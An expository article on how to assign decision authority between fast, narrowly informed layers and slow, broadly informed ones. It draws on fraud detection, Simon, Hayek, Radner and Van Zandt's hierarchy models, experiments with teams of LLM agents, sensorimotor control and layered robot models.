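# Assigning decision authority across layers of a hierarchy: breadth of information versus speed of response

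## Layers, information and delay

Many systems divide decisions among parts that differ in what they know and how quickly they can act. A shop manager can settle a complaint on the spot, while head office, which has figures from every branch, may need a week. A software agent can finish a task before its human supervisor has opened the report. The designer of such a system has to decide which part gets the final word on which matter. Breadth of information and speed of response are both sensible grounds for choosing, but they tend to favor different parts because the one with the wider view usually responds later. The problem is old in economics and control engineering, and it has returned with AI systems that work faster than the people responsible for them.

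A *layer* is a part of a system that decides at its own pace and with its own information. Control engineers place the slower, more complex layers higher and the faster, more rigid ones lower. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) applies this convention to aircraft and robots. Whether a higher layer should also overrule a lower one is a separate question. A layer's *breadth of information* is how much of the system and its surroundings a decision takes into account. Its *response time* is the time from an event to when the layer's decision about it takes effect. A committee that reaches a verdict in ten minutes, and then needs an hour to get the order to the people who act on it, has a response time of seventy minutes.

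*Decision authority* is the right to have one's decision take effect. A layer that only advises may be right every time and still change nothing, since whoever holds the authority can ignore it. A *veto* is the power to stop an action without the power to choose another. In the five-layer design in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, simple if-then rules can refuse a card payment within milliseconds but leave the card active, which is in effect a veto over one transaction. A statistical model then scores the payments that got through and raises alerts. These alerts are advice, since investigators can check only a few a day and may ignore further ones if too many turn out to be false. The investigators phone the cardholder and settle whether the payment was fraud. They also write the if-then rules, so the fastest refusals apply judgments that people made earlier.

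### The basic comparison

A simplified example of such a system, with invented figures, shows how breadth of information trades off against speed. A bank holds a doubtful card payment until one layer approves or refuses it. A model that looks only at that transaction answers at once and is wrong in 4% of cases. A second system, which compares activity across accounts, takes 2 minutes and is wrong in 2% of cases. A human team, which also knows the legal position and the customer's circumstances, takes 3 hours and is wrong in 1%. An error costs $200 on average, whether the bank lets a fraud through or turns away a good customer.

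Authority should then go to the layer with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = (error rate × cost of an error) + (cost of delay per minute × response time in minutes)

Errors cost $8 per payment with the model, $4 with the account comparison and $2 with the team. The remaining cost depends on how expensive each minute of delay is.

| Cost of delay | Model, at once | Account comparison, 2 minutes | Human team, 3 hours |
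|---|---|---|---|
| $0.005 per minute | $8.00 | $4.01 | $2.90 |
| $0.50 per minute | $8.00 | $5.00 | $92.00 |
| $5 per minute | $8.00 | $14.00 | $902.00 |

When delay costs 50 cents a minute, the account comparison is the best choice. At $5 a minute the model is best, although it is wrong four times as often as the team, and at half a cent the team is best. Moving up a layer pays only if it saves more on errors than the extra minutes cost. Moving from the model to the account comparison saves $4 and adds 2 minutes, so it pays only if a minute costs less than $2. Moving on to the team saves another $2 but adds 178 minutes, so it pays only below about 1.1 cents a minute. These limits rise in proportion to the cost of an error. With delay at 50 cents a minute, an error would have to cost more than $8,900 before the team became the best choice.

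The slow layer in this comparison need not consist of people. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) attributes the slowness of fraud specialists to the many internal and external sources they consult. *FAA Framework* (2025) tries large language models on that investigative work, including the borderline cases where a detection model is least confident. If a program matched the team's 1% error rate and took five minutes, at 50 cents a minute its total cost would be $4.50, and it would replace the account comparison.

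The error rates of 4%, 2% and 1% make sense only for payments that already look doubtful. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 30 million real transactions, of which 0.0263% were fraudulent. A bank that approved all of them would have been wrong only 0.0263% of the time, far less often than the human team in the example.

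Their data also show how much waiting improved fraud detection in one case. A check during the payment has about a tenth of a second, so it usually relies on raw information about that one transaction, while later checks can use more. The researchers compared two neural networks that each read five transactions on a card. One judged a payment from the four before it, and the other from the two before and the two after. The network with later transactions scored 0.381, against 0.336 for the other, on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching frauds without raising false alarms. Waiting did little harm, because the human layer was slower still. Investigators had blocked only about 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and by the end of that day about 78% of the cards had made two further transactions. The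 researchers acknowledge that later transactions can't help the check made during the payment.

A constant cost per minute is also a simplification. Card fraud often comes in short runs of fraudulent transactions at high rates and amounts, which *Development of New Methods for Detection & Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) calls attacks, so most of the damage can happen in the first minutes. Suppose delay costs 50 cents a minute for two minutes and nothing after that, because the thief has reached the card's limit. The team's total then drops from $92 to $3, which is lower than either machine's.

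### Why most fast decisions can stay local

In the example, wider information always reduces errors. In practice, the size of the reduction depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another within the time available. The classic account of this is *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by the organisation theorist Herbert Simon. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions among its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part.

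His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has a different temperature. If the cubicles are of equal size, the temperature T of cubicle i changes at the rate

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where rᵢⱼ measures how readily heat passes between cubicles i and j. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. After several hours each room has settled at nearly one temperature, while the rooms may still differ a good deal from each other. After several days the whole building is almost uniform.

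Simon proposed that in nearly decomposable systems, the short-run behavior of each part is almost independent of the short-run behavior of the others, while in the long run each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way. For example, someone adjusting a heater this morning needs to know only about that room. Someone planning next week's heating needs information about the whole building, but one thermometer per room is enough. Where a system is nearly decomposable, then, most fast decisions need only local information, and the higher layer can work from summaries.

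Simon was more cautious about organisations than about heat. He thought it "probably true" that social systems also have fast dynamics in their small units and slow dynamics in their large ones, and he cited the general belief that executives plan further ahead the higher they sit, but he offered no measurements for either. He acknowledged that almost no conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, though he held that the property is common among existing ones. His own example of an economy needed an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most industries. The commentary *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that non-linearity is a problem for the view, because a weak link can carry a large disturbance where effects are out of proportion to their causes.

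In card payments, one customer's groceries are almost no help in predicting another customer's train ticket, so a model that ignores other accounts normally loses little. But when thieves copy thousands of card numbers from one shop, fraud appears within the same hour on accounts that had no previous connection.

### Hayek's argument for the person on the spot

Near-decomposability implies that a local layer can often manage without the wider view. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that a central layer often cannot obtain the local view at all, or cannot obtain it in time to use it. He reasoned that economic problems arise only from change, and that the first people to know of a change are those it affects, such as the shipper with a half-empty steamer or the manager with an idle machine. If their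 knowledge had to go to a central board, which then combined everything and issued orders, the chance to use it would often have passed. Hayek concluded that decentralisation was necessary so that local knowledge would be "promptly used". *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) later took that phrase as the theme of a formal model of delay.

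Hayek's second argument is that statistics lump together things that differ in place, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those particulars. Faster communication does not solve this problem, because a centre that received its statistics instantly would still lack the particulars. How serious the problem is depends on how much detail a centre can receive and use, which is far more now than in 1945. The argument about promptness depends instead on how fast circumstances change. Hayek granted that central planning would be a much less formidable task if plans could stand for long periods.

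Hayek did not think local knowledge was sufficient either. The "man on the spot" still has to fit his decisions into a larger pattern he cannot observe, and Hayek's answer was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. In the bank, a risk score for each shop could serve a similar purpose. The slower layers would revise it as they learned of thefts, and the model would use it along with the transaction. The fast layer would then have a summary of the wider information, though only as current as the last revision.

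### Four kinds of decision

Decisions differ in how quickly delay does harm (fast or slow) and in how far their consequences spread (local or wide), which gives four kinds. Approving a single card payment is fast and local, and it belongs with the lowest layer that is accurate enough. A customer's dispute over one old payment is slow and local, so the bank can leave it with whoever knows the account, who has time to ask for help. A new policy on which merchants to accept is slow and wide, so it suits the human team, whose three-hour delay hardly matters.

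Decisions are hard to assign when they must be made quickly and have wide consequences. German banks faced one in late August 2025, after millions of suspicious direct debits arrived from PayPal. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* cites a newspaper account that the banks stopped payments worth more than €10 billion, although a banking source gave Reuters a range from hundreds of millions to billions. Letting the debits through risked large-scale fraud, but TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* reported that stopping them delayed money for online merchants and customers.

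A decision is hard to assign when it needs both broad information and a fast response. Suppose the invented bank must decide whether to stop every payment through one large service, and that a wrong decision now costs $2 million and each minute of delay $5,000. The model works from single transactions, which makes it poorly suited to judging a whole service, so assume it errs 40% of the time, the account comparison 20%, and the team still 1%. The expected costs, including delay, are $800,000 for the model, $410,000 for the account comparison and $920,000 for the team. If delay cost only $50 a minute, the team's total would fall to $29,000. At $5,000 a minute, only a layer with the team's accuracy and a two-minute response would come close to that, at $30,000, and the bank does not have one.

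## Why wider information takes longer to use

The invented bank needed a layer that was as accurate as the human team and could respond in two minutes. Hiring more investigators and dividing the reading among them would help up to a point. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) worked out how much dividing the work in this way can achieve. He treated managers as information processors of limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many managers it employs and by the delay between receiving information and implementing a decision.

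### Combining reports in parallel

Suppose 64 reports arrive at once, and a manager needs an hour to read one and combine it with what he has read so far. Combining might mean adding up sales figures, or keeping the better of two investment projects. A manager working alone takes 64 hours. Several managers can split the reports, but someone must then combine their results, and each round of combining can't start until the previous one finishes.

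In the fastest arrangement, every manager first reads an equal share. Half of them then hand their results to the other half, who combine these with their own. Half of the remaining managers do the same, and so on until one person holds the final result. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, give the time that P managers need for N reports as

time = N/P + log₂ P

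where P is a power of 2 that divides N. Eight managers get through the 64 reports in 11 hours, 16 managers in 8 and 32 managers in 7. Sixty-four managers also take 7 hours, because the hour they save on reading goes on an extra round of combining. With 128 reports the shortest time is 8 hours. Each doubling of the number of reports adds an hour, however many people the organisation hires. The delay grows with log N, which is slow, but it never stops growing.

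More familiar hierarchies take longer than Radner's arrangement, in which eight managers process 56 reports in 10 hours. If seven of the managers read the reports and the eighth only combines their results, the work takes 15 hours, because the eighth has to go through seven results one at a time. A pyramid of seven managers in which every boss has two subordinates takes 18 hours, because only the bottom four read any reports.

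Schulte and Grüner also consider managers who sometimes make mistakes when comparing two projects. Radner's arrangement was still the most likely of the three to pick the best project. If each comparison is right 90% of the time and there are 56 projects, their model implies that the chance of picking the best one is 49% under Radner's arrangement, 44% under the single boss and 40% under the pyramid. The chance is only 16% for a manager working alone, because the best project has to survive every comparison it enters, and it can face many when one person compares all the projects in sequence. Dividing the work can therefore improve both speed and accuracy. The result applies only to choosing a single item from one batch by comparing pairs.

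### How information loses value with age

Delay does harm only if conditions change while managers process information, so a model must include such changes to measure the harm. Van Zandt (1997) built such a model in *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* and used it to distinguish sharing information processing from sharing decisions. Radner's managers share the processing but produce a single decision. Van Zandt showed that dividing the decisions as well can be beneficial because processing takes time, even when communication costs nothing. Lower tiers can reallocate resources quickly within small groups, while higher tiers use older information to move resources between groups.

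Van Zandt's later paper, *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (2002), quantifies this for an organisation that repeatedly divides a resource, such as a budget, among units whose needs keep changing. Information about the units flows up through a hierarchy of offices, each summarising it for the one above. Budgets flow down, and each office divides what it receives among its direct subordinates, which are either units or lower offices. Tiers are numbered from the bottom, so an office directly above the units is in tier 1.

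The value of an office in tier h, compared with dividing the resource without any information, is

value = σ²(s − 1)b^L

- σ² measures how much the units' circumstances vary. If they hardly vary, moving resources around gains little.
- s is the number of direct subordinates. An office with one subordinate has nothing to divide, which is why the formula uses s − 1.
- b is the correlation between old and new information, a number between 0 and 1. At b = 0.9, information that is one period old is worth 90% as much as fresh information, and information two periods old is worth 81%. A low b means a fast-changing environment.
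- L is the *cumulative lag*, the age of the information the office uses, after all the delays in gathering it and sending decisions back down.

The lag has its own formula:

L = µ(αh + log n)

Here n is the number of units at all levels below the office, and µ is the time managers need for a basic task. The term log n is the time it takes to combine information about n units, which is the delay that Radner's model accounts for. The constant α is a fixed delay at every tier for interpreting the figures and working out the subordinates' budgets.

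Sending decisions down the hierarchy also adds to the lag, though less obviously than sending information up. If a lower office needs three periods to divide its budget, the office above has to announce that budget three periods early. By the time the units receive the money, the information used to set the budget has aged three more periods.

### An example with 64 units

In an example organisation with 64 units, σ², µ and α equal 1, logarithms are to base 2, and we assume for now that managers cost nothing. If a single central office allocates everything, it is in tier 1 with 64 subordinates, so its lag is 1 + 6 = 7 periods and its value is 63b⁷.

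The alternative is eight local offices with eight units each, under a root office. Each local office has a lag of 1 + 3 = 4 periods, and the eight together are worth 56b⁴. The root is in tier 2 and has all 64 units below it, so its lag is 2 + 6 = 8 periods. It has only eight subordinates to divide among and is worth 7b⁸. The values in this table are calculated from Van Zandt's formula; he did not report them himself.

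| Correlation b | One central office | Eight local offices | Root office | Local offices and root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 58.72 | 53.79 | 6.46 | 60.25 |
| 0.9 | 30.13 | 36.74 | 3.01 | 39.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 3.50 | 0.03 | 3.53 |

If information never aged, both arrangements would be worth 63. Splitting the decision between two tiers therefore loses nothing in itself, and the differences in the table come entirely from the age of the information. The split arrangement is worth about 3% more than the central office when the environment changes slowly, about a third more at b = 0.9, and seven times as much at b = 0.5. At b = 0.5, however, both arrangements have lost most of their value, and the root adds almost nothing to what the local offices achieve without it.

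The extra tier gives the local offices information that is three periods fresher than the central office had, but it makes the root's information one period older because the budgets now pass through another level. At b = 0.9, the gain from fresher local information is 9.96, and the loss from older information at the root is 0.33. The gain is larger because most of the decisions are now local. Even at b = 0.99, the new tier would still give a net gain unless the fixed delay α rose from 1 period to about 28.

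The formula also gives the number of units a single office should cover if it is the only tier. Among group sizes that are powers of 2, the value per unit peaks at 64 units when b is 0.99, at 8 when b is 0.9, and at 2 when b is 0.5. Beyond those sizes, each added unit creates new ways to move resources, but that gain is smaller than the loss from having older information about all the other units.

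### Faster change and faster processing

Van Zandt's general results are consistent with the example. As the environment changes faster, the best hierarchies become smaller and more decentralised internally, with fewer subordinates per office. Faster processing has the opposite effect. Halving µ at b = 0.9 raises the central office's figure from 30.1 to 43.6 and the two-tier arrangement's from 39.8 to 50.0, so the two-tier arrangement's advantage shrinks from 9.6 to 6.4.

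Van Zandt observed that information technology speeds up both a firm's own managers and its competitors, so each firm's surroundings also change faster. Centralisation could therefore increase or decrease. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 1994 that investment in information technology was associated with smaller firms, although theory alone suggests that faster processing should allow larger ones. Van Zandt and Radner had already noted that a faster-changing market would reconcile the two, but they left this as an open empirical question.

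Any wage for managers, however small, gives an organisation a maximum size. If managers were free, an office that coordinates two or more equal groups would always add some value, however stale its information, so an organisation that could keep adding tiers would have no maximum size. Suppose an office costs 0.02 per direct subordinate, so that each office in the example costs 0.16. At b = 0.9 the root is worth 3.01, far more than it costs. At b = 0.5 it is worth only 0.03, so the organisation should close it and let the eight groups run independently. It should keep the local offices, which are still worth 0.44 each.

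Van Zandt called this paper preliminary, and he checked some of the mathematics numerically where he had no full proof. It assumes identical units whose needs vary independently, and hierarchies in which every office in a tier has the same number of subordinates. It also leaves out markets, and he argued that letting independent organisations trade with each other would lower the maximum size further.

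### How recent information gets crowded out

The arithmetic so far assumes a single lag for all the information an office uses. Van Zandt and Radner allowed a decision to mix old and new information, which is closer to what real organisations do. In their model, a firm forecasts the sum of n changing quantities, such as the demand from n sales offices, and can hire as many people as it likes to help. Even so, only a limited amount of recent information can go into any one forecast.

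Radner's reports show why this limit exists. An organisation can combine at most four reports in three hours, and at most 64 in seven. A decision at noon can therefore use four reports that came in at nine o'clock, but to use 64 it needs reports that came in by five in the morning. A firm with four sales offices can use nine o'clock figures from all of them. A firm with 64 has to choose which offices to hear from late in the morning, and the more recent figures it uses from those offices, the fewer it can use from the rest.

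To isolate this effect, Van Zandt and Radner compared their model with one in which information costs money but takes no time to process. In the second model, a large firm can copy what several small firms do and add up the results, so under one set of assumptions its average costs stay constant as it grows. When processing takes time, adding up the results adds a delay, so the large firm acts on older information than the small firms do, and its average costs eventually rise.

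Large organisations have two advantages. Independent ups and downs partly cancel out in a large total, and information about one sales office may help to predict demand at another. Under some assumptions, these advantages outweigh the delay in using wider information, because a large firm can use a few recent figures and fill in the rest with older ones. The case for local authority is therefore strongest when information about one unit does little to help predict what will soon happen at another.

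Everyone in these models also wants the same thing. Van Zandt and Radner set aside incentives and governance, so no local office exaggerates its needs to get a bigger budget. Where layers have different goals, such exaggeration can be a problem in addition to delay.

### Tests on teams of AI agents

Radner and Van Zandt had human administrators in mind, but their assumptions also suit AI agents. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine and reacting to the results. It needs time to read and write, and it has to send what it knows to other agents in messages. Researchers can also run the same agents under different arrangements, which is hard to do with firms.

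The largest comparison is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In centralised teams, an orchestrator agent assigned work to three others and checked and assembled their work. In decentralised teams, three agents debated with each other. In independent teams, the agents did not communicate. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct exchange between the agents. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

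The table gives average success rates on the four sets that included at least 50 tasks.

| Type of task | One agent | Decentralised team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Searching the web | 0.318 | 0.347 | 0.319 |
| Routine office work | 0.629 | 0.664 | 0.621 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | 0.332 | 0.282 |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft can't be usefully split this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary.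 Simon argued that decisions can be left to the parts of a system when it is nearly decomposable, and the same condition seems to matter for these teams.

Averaged over all six sets, decentralised teams, single agents and centralised teams performed almost equally, succeeding on 47.7%, 46.6% and 46.3% of tasks respectively. Independent agents succeeded on 37.0%. The best-supported finding was that adding agents helps less once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so this finding implies that a team should now help less on the same tasks than it did then.

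Kim and colleagues also reported that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, rather than the number of wrong answers. Measured by the share of failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success.

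The study measured the benefits of wider information and central checking, and the effort they require, but it could not show how much the delay matters when conditions change. It counted turns, which averaged 7.2 for a single agent, 26.1 for a decentralised team and 27.7 for a centralised team. Turns do not measure elapsed time, because several agents can take theirs simultaneously. A Minecraft recipe also stays the same while the agents confer. In Van Zandt's terms, b was close to 1 on such tasks, which makes old information nearly as good as new.

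Later work on success rates also found no arrangement that is best for every type of task. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied the size of the pieces of work that agents received and the probability that each piece went to a decentralised group. For some types of task, one setting was clearly best, while for others the setting made little difference.

#### Experiments that measured time

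Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, measured elapsed time. Teams of one to five agents wrote code for 20 connected subtasks. The researchers compared the speed of the teams with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the most that extra processors can help:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where s is now the number of agents and p is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel. With five agents, the limit is about 3.6 times the speed of one agent when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7 times at 50%, and 1.2 times at 20%. The teams followed this order. Work with many dependencies gained almost nothing from more agents, and even on the most parallel work the teams fell short of the limit overall.

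Who assigned the work also mattered. In the runs described so far, the researchers had told each agent which subtasks to do. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the teams ran into conflicting changes, extra communication and delays caused by slow members. The apparent advantage of central direction leaves out planning time, because the researchers had allocated the subtasks before the clock started. A central planner that had to read all 20 subtasks first would have lost some of that advantage. The code also changed only through the agents' own edits while they worked, so this experiment too provides little evidence about the effects of information going out of date.

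In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to the situation in Van Zandt's model by building a shooting game that keeps running while the agents think. Most earlier tests of this kind paused the game until every agent had chosen its move. Here, each agent takes the latest view of the game, works out an action and submits it. The game advances at fixed intervals and uses a default action for any agent that has nothing ready. In the cooperative version, four agents have five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them.

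All five models tested cooperated less well under this time pressure. Central control could improve the agents' coordination, but it also slowed their responses, and the delay could cancel the benefit. The theory predicts this pattern, but the game tests only one kind of cooperation and moves far faster than most organisations.

A central layer can also halt the whole team if it misjudges the current situation. *DynaHMRC* (2026) compared teams of robots that planned for themselves with a system called COHERENT, in which one language model planned for the whole team from a compressed summary of its progress. In one failed run, the central model misjudged how far the work had got, which left all the robots idle and delayed their response to a missing object. The decentralised method generally did better. It combined local planning with occasional coordination across the team, much like the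 local offices and root in the 64-unit example. The researchers designed this method themselves, so its advantage needs independent confirmation.

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) studied agents that share a memory, where one agent may change a fact that another has used in its plan. It measured how long agents waited to learn of such changes before acting, under different rules and rates of change. When every change was announced to every agent, the median wait rose from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action as changes became 64 times more frequent. Under a second rule, which the researchers designed themselves, an agent checked with the owner of the data just before acting. Its median wait stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds at every rate.

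When little changed, keeping everyone fully informed was quicker than checking only at the moment of action, but it was slower when much changed. A third rule, which relied on a central record of what each plan depended on, never gave the shortest wait of the three, at any rate of change or on any network tested.

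## Dividing control between a fast layer and a slow one

In the bank case, each payment went to a single layer, which had to be both quick enough and well informed enough. A system can sometimes have two layers act at the same time instead, each correcting for the disturbances it handles best. A mountain biker, for example, sees a bend in the trail seconds before reaching it and has time to plan the turn. But when a rock jolts the front wheel without warning, reflexes have to correct for it before the rider has thought about it.

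In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a mathematical model of this rider and tested parts of it on people steering along a trail on a screen. In the model, a layer's delay and the amount of information it can pass on limit how well it can perform.

### The limit on a single layer

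Let x(t) be the rider's distance from the centre of the trail at time step t. It changes as

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) + u(t)

where w is the disturbance from bumps and bends, and u is the correction. In each step the disturbance can push the rider up to one unit to either side. Whatever strategy the layer uses, its worst-case error is at least

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

- T is the layer's delay minus its *advance warning*, which is the time between learning of a disturbance and feeling its effect.
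- R is the signalling rate, the number of bits of information the layer can pass on in each step.

The first term is the error caused by delay. If no correction arrives for five steps, the disturbance can push the rider five units off the trail. With enough warning, T falls to zero or below and this term disappears.

The second term is the error due to imprecision. Suppose T = 1 and R = 1, so the bound is 2. A rider who could be anywhere within 2 units of the centre can use one bit to signal which side he is on. The best correction is one unit back towards the centre, which leaves him within 1 unit of it. A new disturbance can add another unit, so the worst case is 2 again. Each further bit cuts the second term by at least half, and at R = 5 it is 1/31, or about 0.03.

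Consider a slower but more precise layer, with R = 5 and a delay of five steps. Without warning, its bound is 5.03, much worse than the crude fast layer's 2, although it has far more exact information about the rider's position. Five steps of warning cut the bound to 0.03. With the same warning, the fast layer would still have an error of 1, because it is limited to one bit per step.

The slow layer can therefore be in charge only when there is enough warning. In the invented bank, the human team knows the date of a holiday sales rush weeks ahead, so it can set suitable limits in time. A theft of thousands of card numbers would probably come with too little warning for the team to do the same.

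### Adding a second layer

When a reflex layer handles the bumps and a planning layer handles the bends, the worst-case error is at least

ε × (T_low + 1/(2^R_low − 1)) + 1/(2^R_high − 1)

Here ε is the size of the largest bump relative to the largest bend. T_low is the total delay of the reflex layer, and R_low and R_high are the signalling rates of the reflex and planning layers. The planning layer has no delay term because the formula assumes that the rider sees each bend early enough for planning to finish in time. Nakahira and colleagues showed that some controller reaches this bound.

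Suppose the bumps are a tenth the size of the bends for the two layers described above. The reflexes contribute 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2 and the planning layer 0.03, so the total bound is about 0.23. If the fast layer worked alone, without advance warning of bends, its bound for both kinds of disturbance would be 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. The slow layer alone would handle the bends as well as it does in the combined system, but it would respond late to every bump, so its bound would be about 0.54 even if it could use its full signalling rate on both tasks.

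Nearly all of the 0.23 comes from the bumps. Making the planning layer perfectly precise would reduce it only to 0.2, while giving the reflexes a second bit per step would reduce it to about 0.17, so improving the better-informed layer is not always the best use of money.

The model also gives a reason for the two layers to be physically different. A nerve of a given thickness can contain many thin fibres, which together carry a lot of information slowly, or a few thick ones, which carry less information but faster. Nakahira and colleagues represent this by making the signalling rate proportional to the delay. With the values behind one of their charts (a rate of 0.1 bits for each step of delay, 100 steps of warning for bends, and bumps as large as bends), the lowest possible error is 7.1 if each layer has its own kind of nerve and 9.8 if both must use the same kind. The best reflex nerve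 has a delay of about four steps, while the planning layer can use almost all of its hundred steps to gain precision. The researchers call the advantage of using different nerves a "diversity-enabled sweet spot".

Sarma, Li and colleagues explain in *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) that the best arrangement in this model is for each layer to work out its own correction and for the muscles to apply the sum. Neither layer waits for the other, and nothing has to choose between their commands. The researchers see a similar division in the immune system, where a general response starts within minutes to hours and a response to the particular infection takes several days longer.

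### Evidence from steering and eye movements

In the first steering experiment, people turned a gaming wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. In one condition, a motor pushed the wheel for half a second at a time to imitate bumps. In another, the trail swung left and right at unpredictable moments. A third combined the two. If the layers work independently, the error in the combined condition should equal the sum of the errors in the other two.

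The correlation between the combined error and that sum was 0.57, and a t-test found no significant difference between them. This is only moderate support for the model, because the sum accounts for about a third of the variation in the combined error, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two are equal.

The second experiment tested the limit on a single layer, with four participants. The researchers delayed the effect of the wheel, made the steering coarser so that it carried only one to seven bits per unit of time, or did both. The delays ranged from 0.4 seconds to minus 0.8 seconds, where a negative delay meant showing the participant more of the trail ahead. When the researchers combined the two changes, they paired finer steering with a longer delay, because more precise signals take longer in a nerve. After allowing for the error people make anyway, they found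 that the total error was roughly the sum of the errors from delay and from coarse steering. This matches the form the model predicts, but four people are too few to show how widely the result applies.

Eye movement is controlled by a similar pair of layers. When the head moves, a reflex turns the eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds, using signals from the inner ear. The slower layer, which follows moving objects by sight, takes about 100 milliseconds to respond. The nerve from the inner ear has about 20,000 fibres with an average diameter of 3 micrometres, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres that average 0.6 micrometres. The reflex needs fewer fibres because it uses only the head's speed in three dimensions. The anatomy was known before the model existed, so its fit with the model is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

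If you hold your head still and wave a hand from side to side, the slower layer has to track it, and the hand starts to blur at one or two cycles per second. If you hold the hand still and shake your head, the faster layer keeps it sharp up to about 20 cycles per second. The slower layer also maintains the faster one. When the reflex turns the eyes too far or too little, the image slips across the retina, and the cerebellum uses that error to adjust the strength of the reflex, which is how people adapt to new glasses.

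### When the disturbances do not separate

The total error equals the sum of the errors from bumps and bends only if the two disturbances are independent and each is small enough for its own layer to control separately. This is near-decomposability again, applied to disturbances instead of the parts of a system. On a real trail, a hard bump also shakes the rider's head and blurs the view of the next bend, so the planning layer has worse information. Nakahira and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may then no longer be additive. Their participants sat in a steady chair, so bumps could not interfere with their vision.

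The model also assumes that the rider stays put when nothing pushes him. A stick balanced on a fingertip, by contrast, falls over without a push. In unstable systems like this, delay can cause growing swings instead of a fixed extra error.

Some disturbances suit neither the fast layer nor the slow one. The PayPal debits came without warning, like a bump, but judging them required broad information. Splitting control helps in such a case only if someone can separate the part that needs an immediate response from the part that can wait.

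### What the layers pass to each other

The planning and reflex layers in the cycling model never need to communicate, but in most machines the slow and fast layers do, because the slow layer's choices determine what the fast layer should do. Matni and colleagues use aircraft as their main example. A guidance system plans a route, and a faster control system adjusts the thrust and steering to follow it. Guidance sends control a *reference trajectory*, the path the aircraft should take. Control sends back the *tracking error*, the gap between that path and the actual one. A third system, navigation, estimates the aircraft's position for both.

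Guidance chooses the aircraft's route, and control decides how to keep the aircraft on it from moment to moment. Guidance does not need data on each gust of wind. If the tracking error stays small, the route is workable, and if the error keeps growing, guidance has a reason to choose another.

Matni and colleagues show how an engineer could derive such layers from a single control problem. In one of their examples, a small wheeled robot must visit a circle in the middle of the floor and then the top right corner. The highest layer divides the floor into a 14-by-14 grid and picks a sequence of squares. A middle layer turns the sequence into a smooth path, and the lowest layer steers the robot along it.

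Solving this as one problem would be hard, since it mixes yes-or-no choices with continuous movement. The method gives each layer its own copy of the robot's path and lets the copies differ slightly, so each layer has a smaller problem to solve. The control methods in each layer keep those differences small. The basic version assumes an exact model of how the robot moves, with no noise. Matni and colleagues leave open how to account for uncertainty systematically.

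### Robots with a slow model and a fast one

Many recent robots use a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes in images and text, to understand instructions such as "put the cup on the table". These models are large and slow. According to *UniFS* (2026), a robot that runs one for every movement can update its actions only 1 to 10 times a second. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, estimate that reacting to slips and contacts requires 20 to 50 updates a second, while the general layout of a scene, such as which objects are present and roughly where, changes only about once a second. The slow model can therefore keep track of the scene and the task while a smaller model controls the movements.

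Figure's *Helix*, a company announcement from 2025, describes humanoid robots that work this way. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second and writes the result to shared memory as a list of numbers. A second model with 80 million parameters controls the upper body 200 times a second, using fresh camera images and the latest version of that list, without ever waiting for the larger model.

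Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor with a third layer, which keeps the robot balanced and runs 1,000 times a second. The company reports that the robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes using a sequence of 61 actions, but gives no success rate over repeated attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also pairs a model for planning with one for action.

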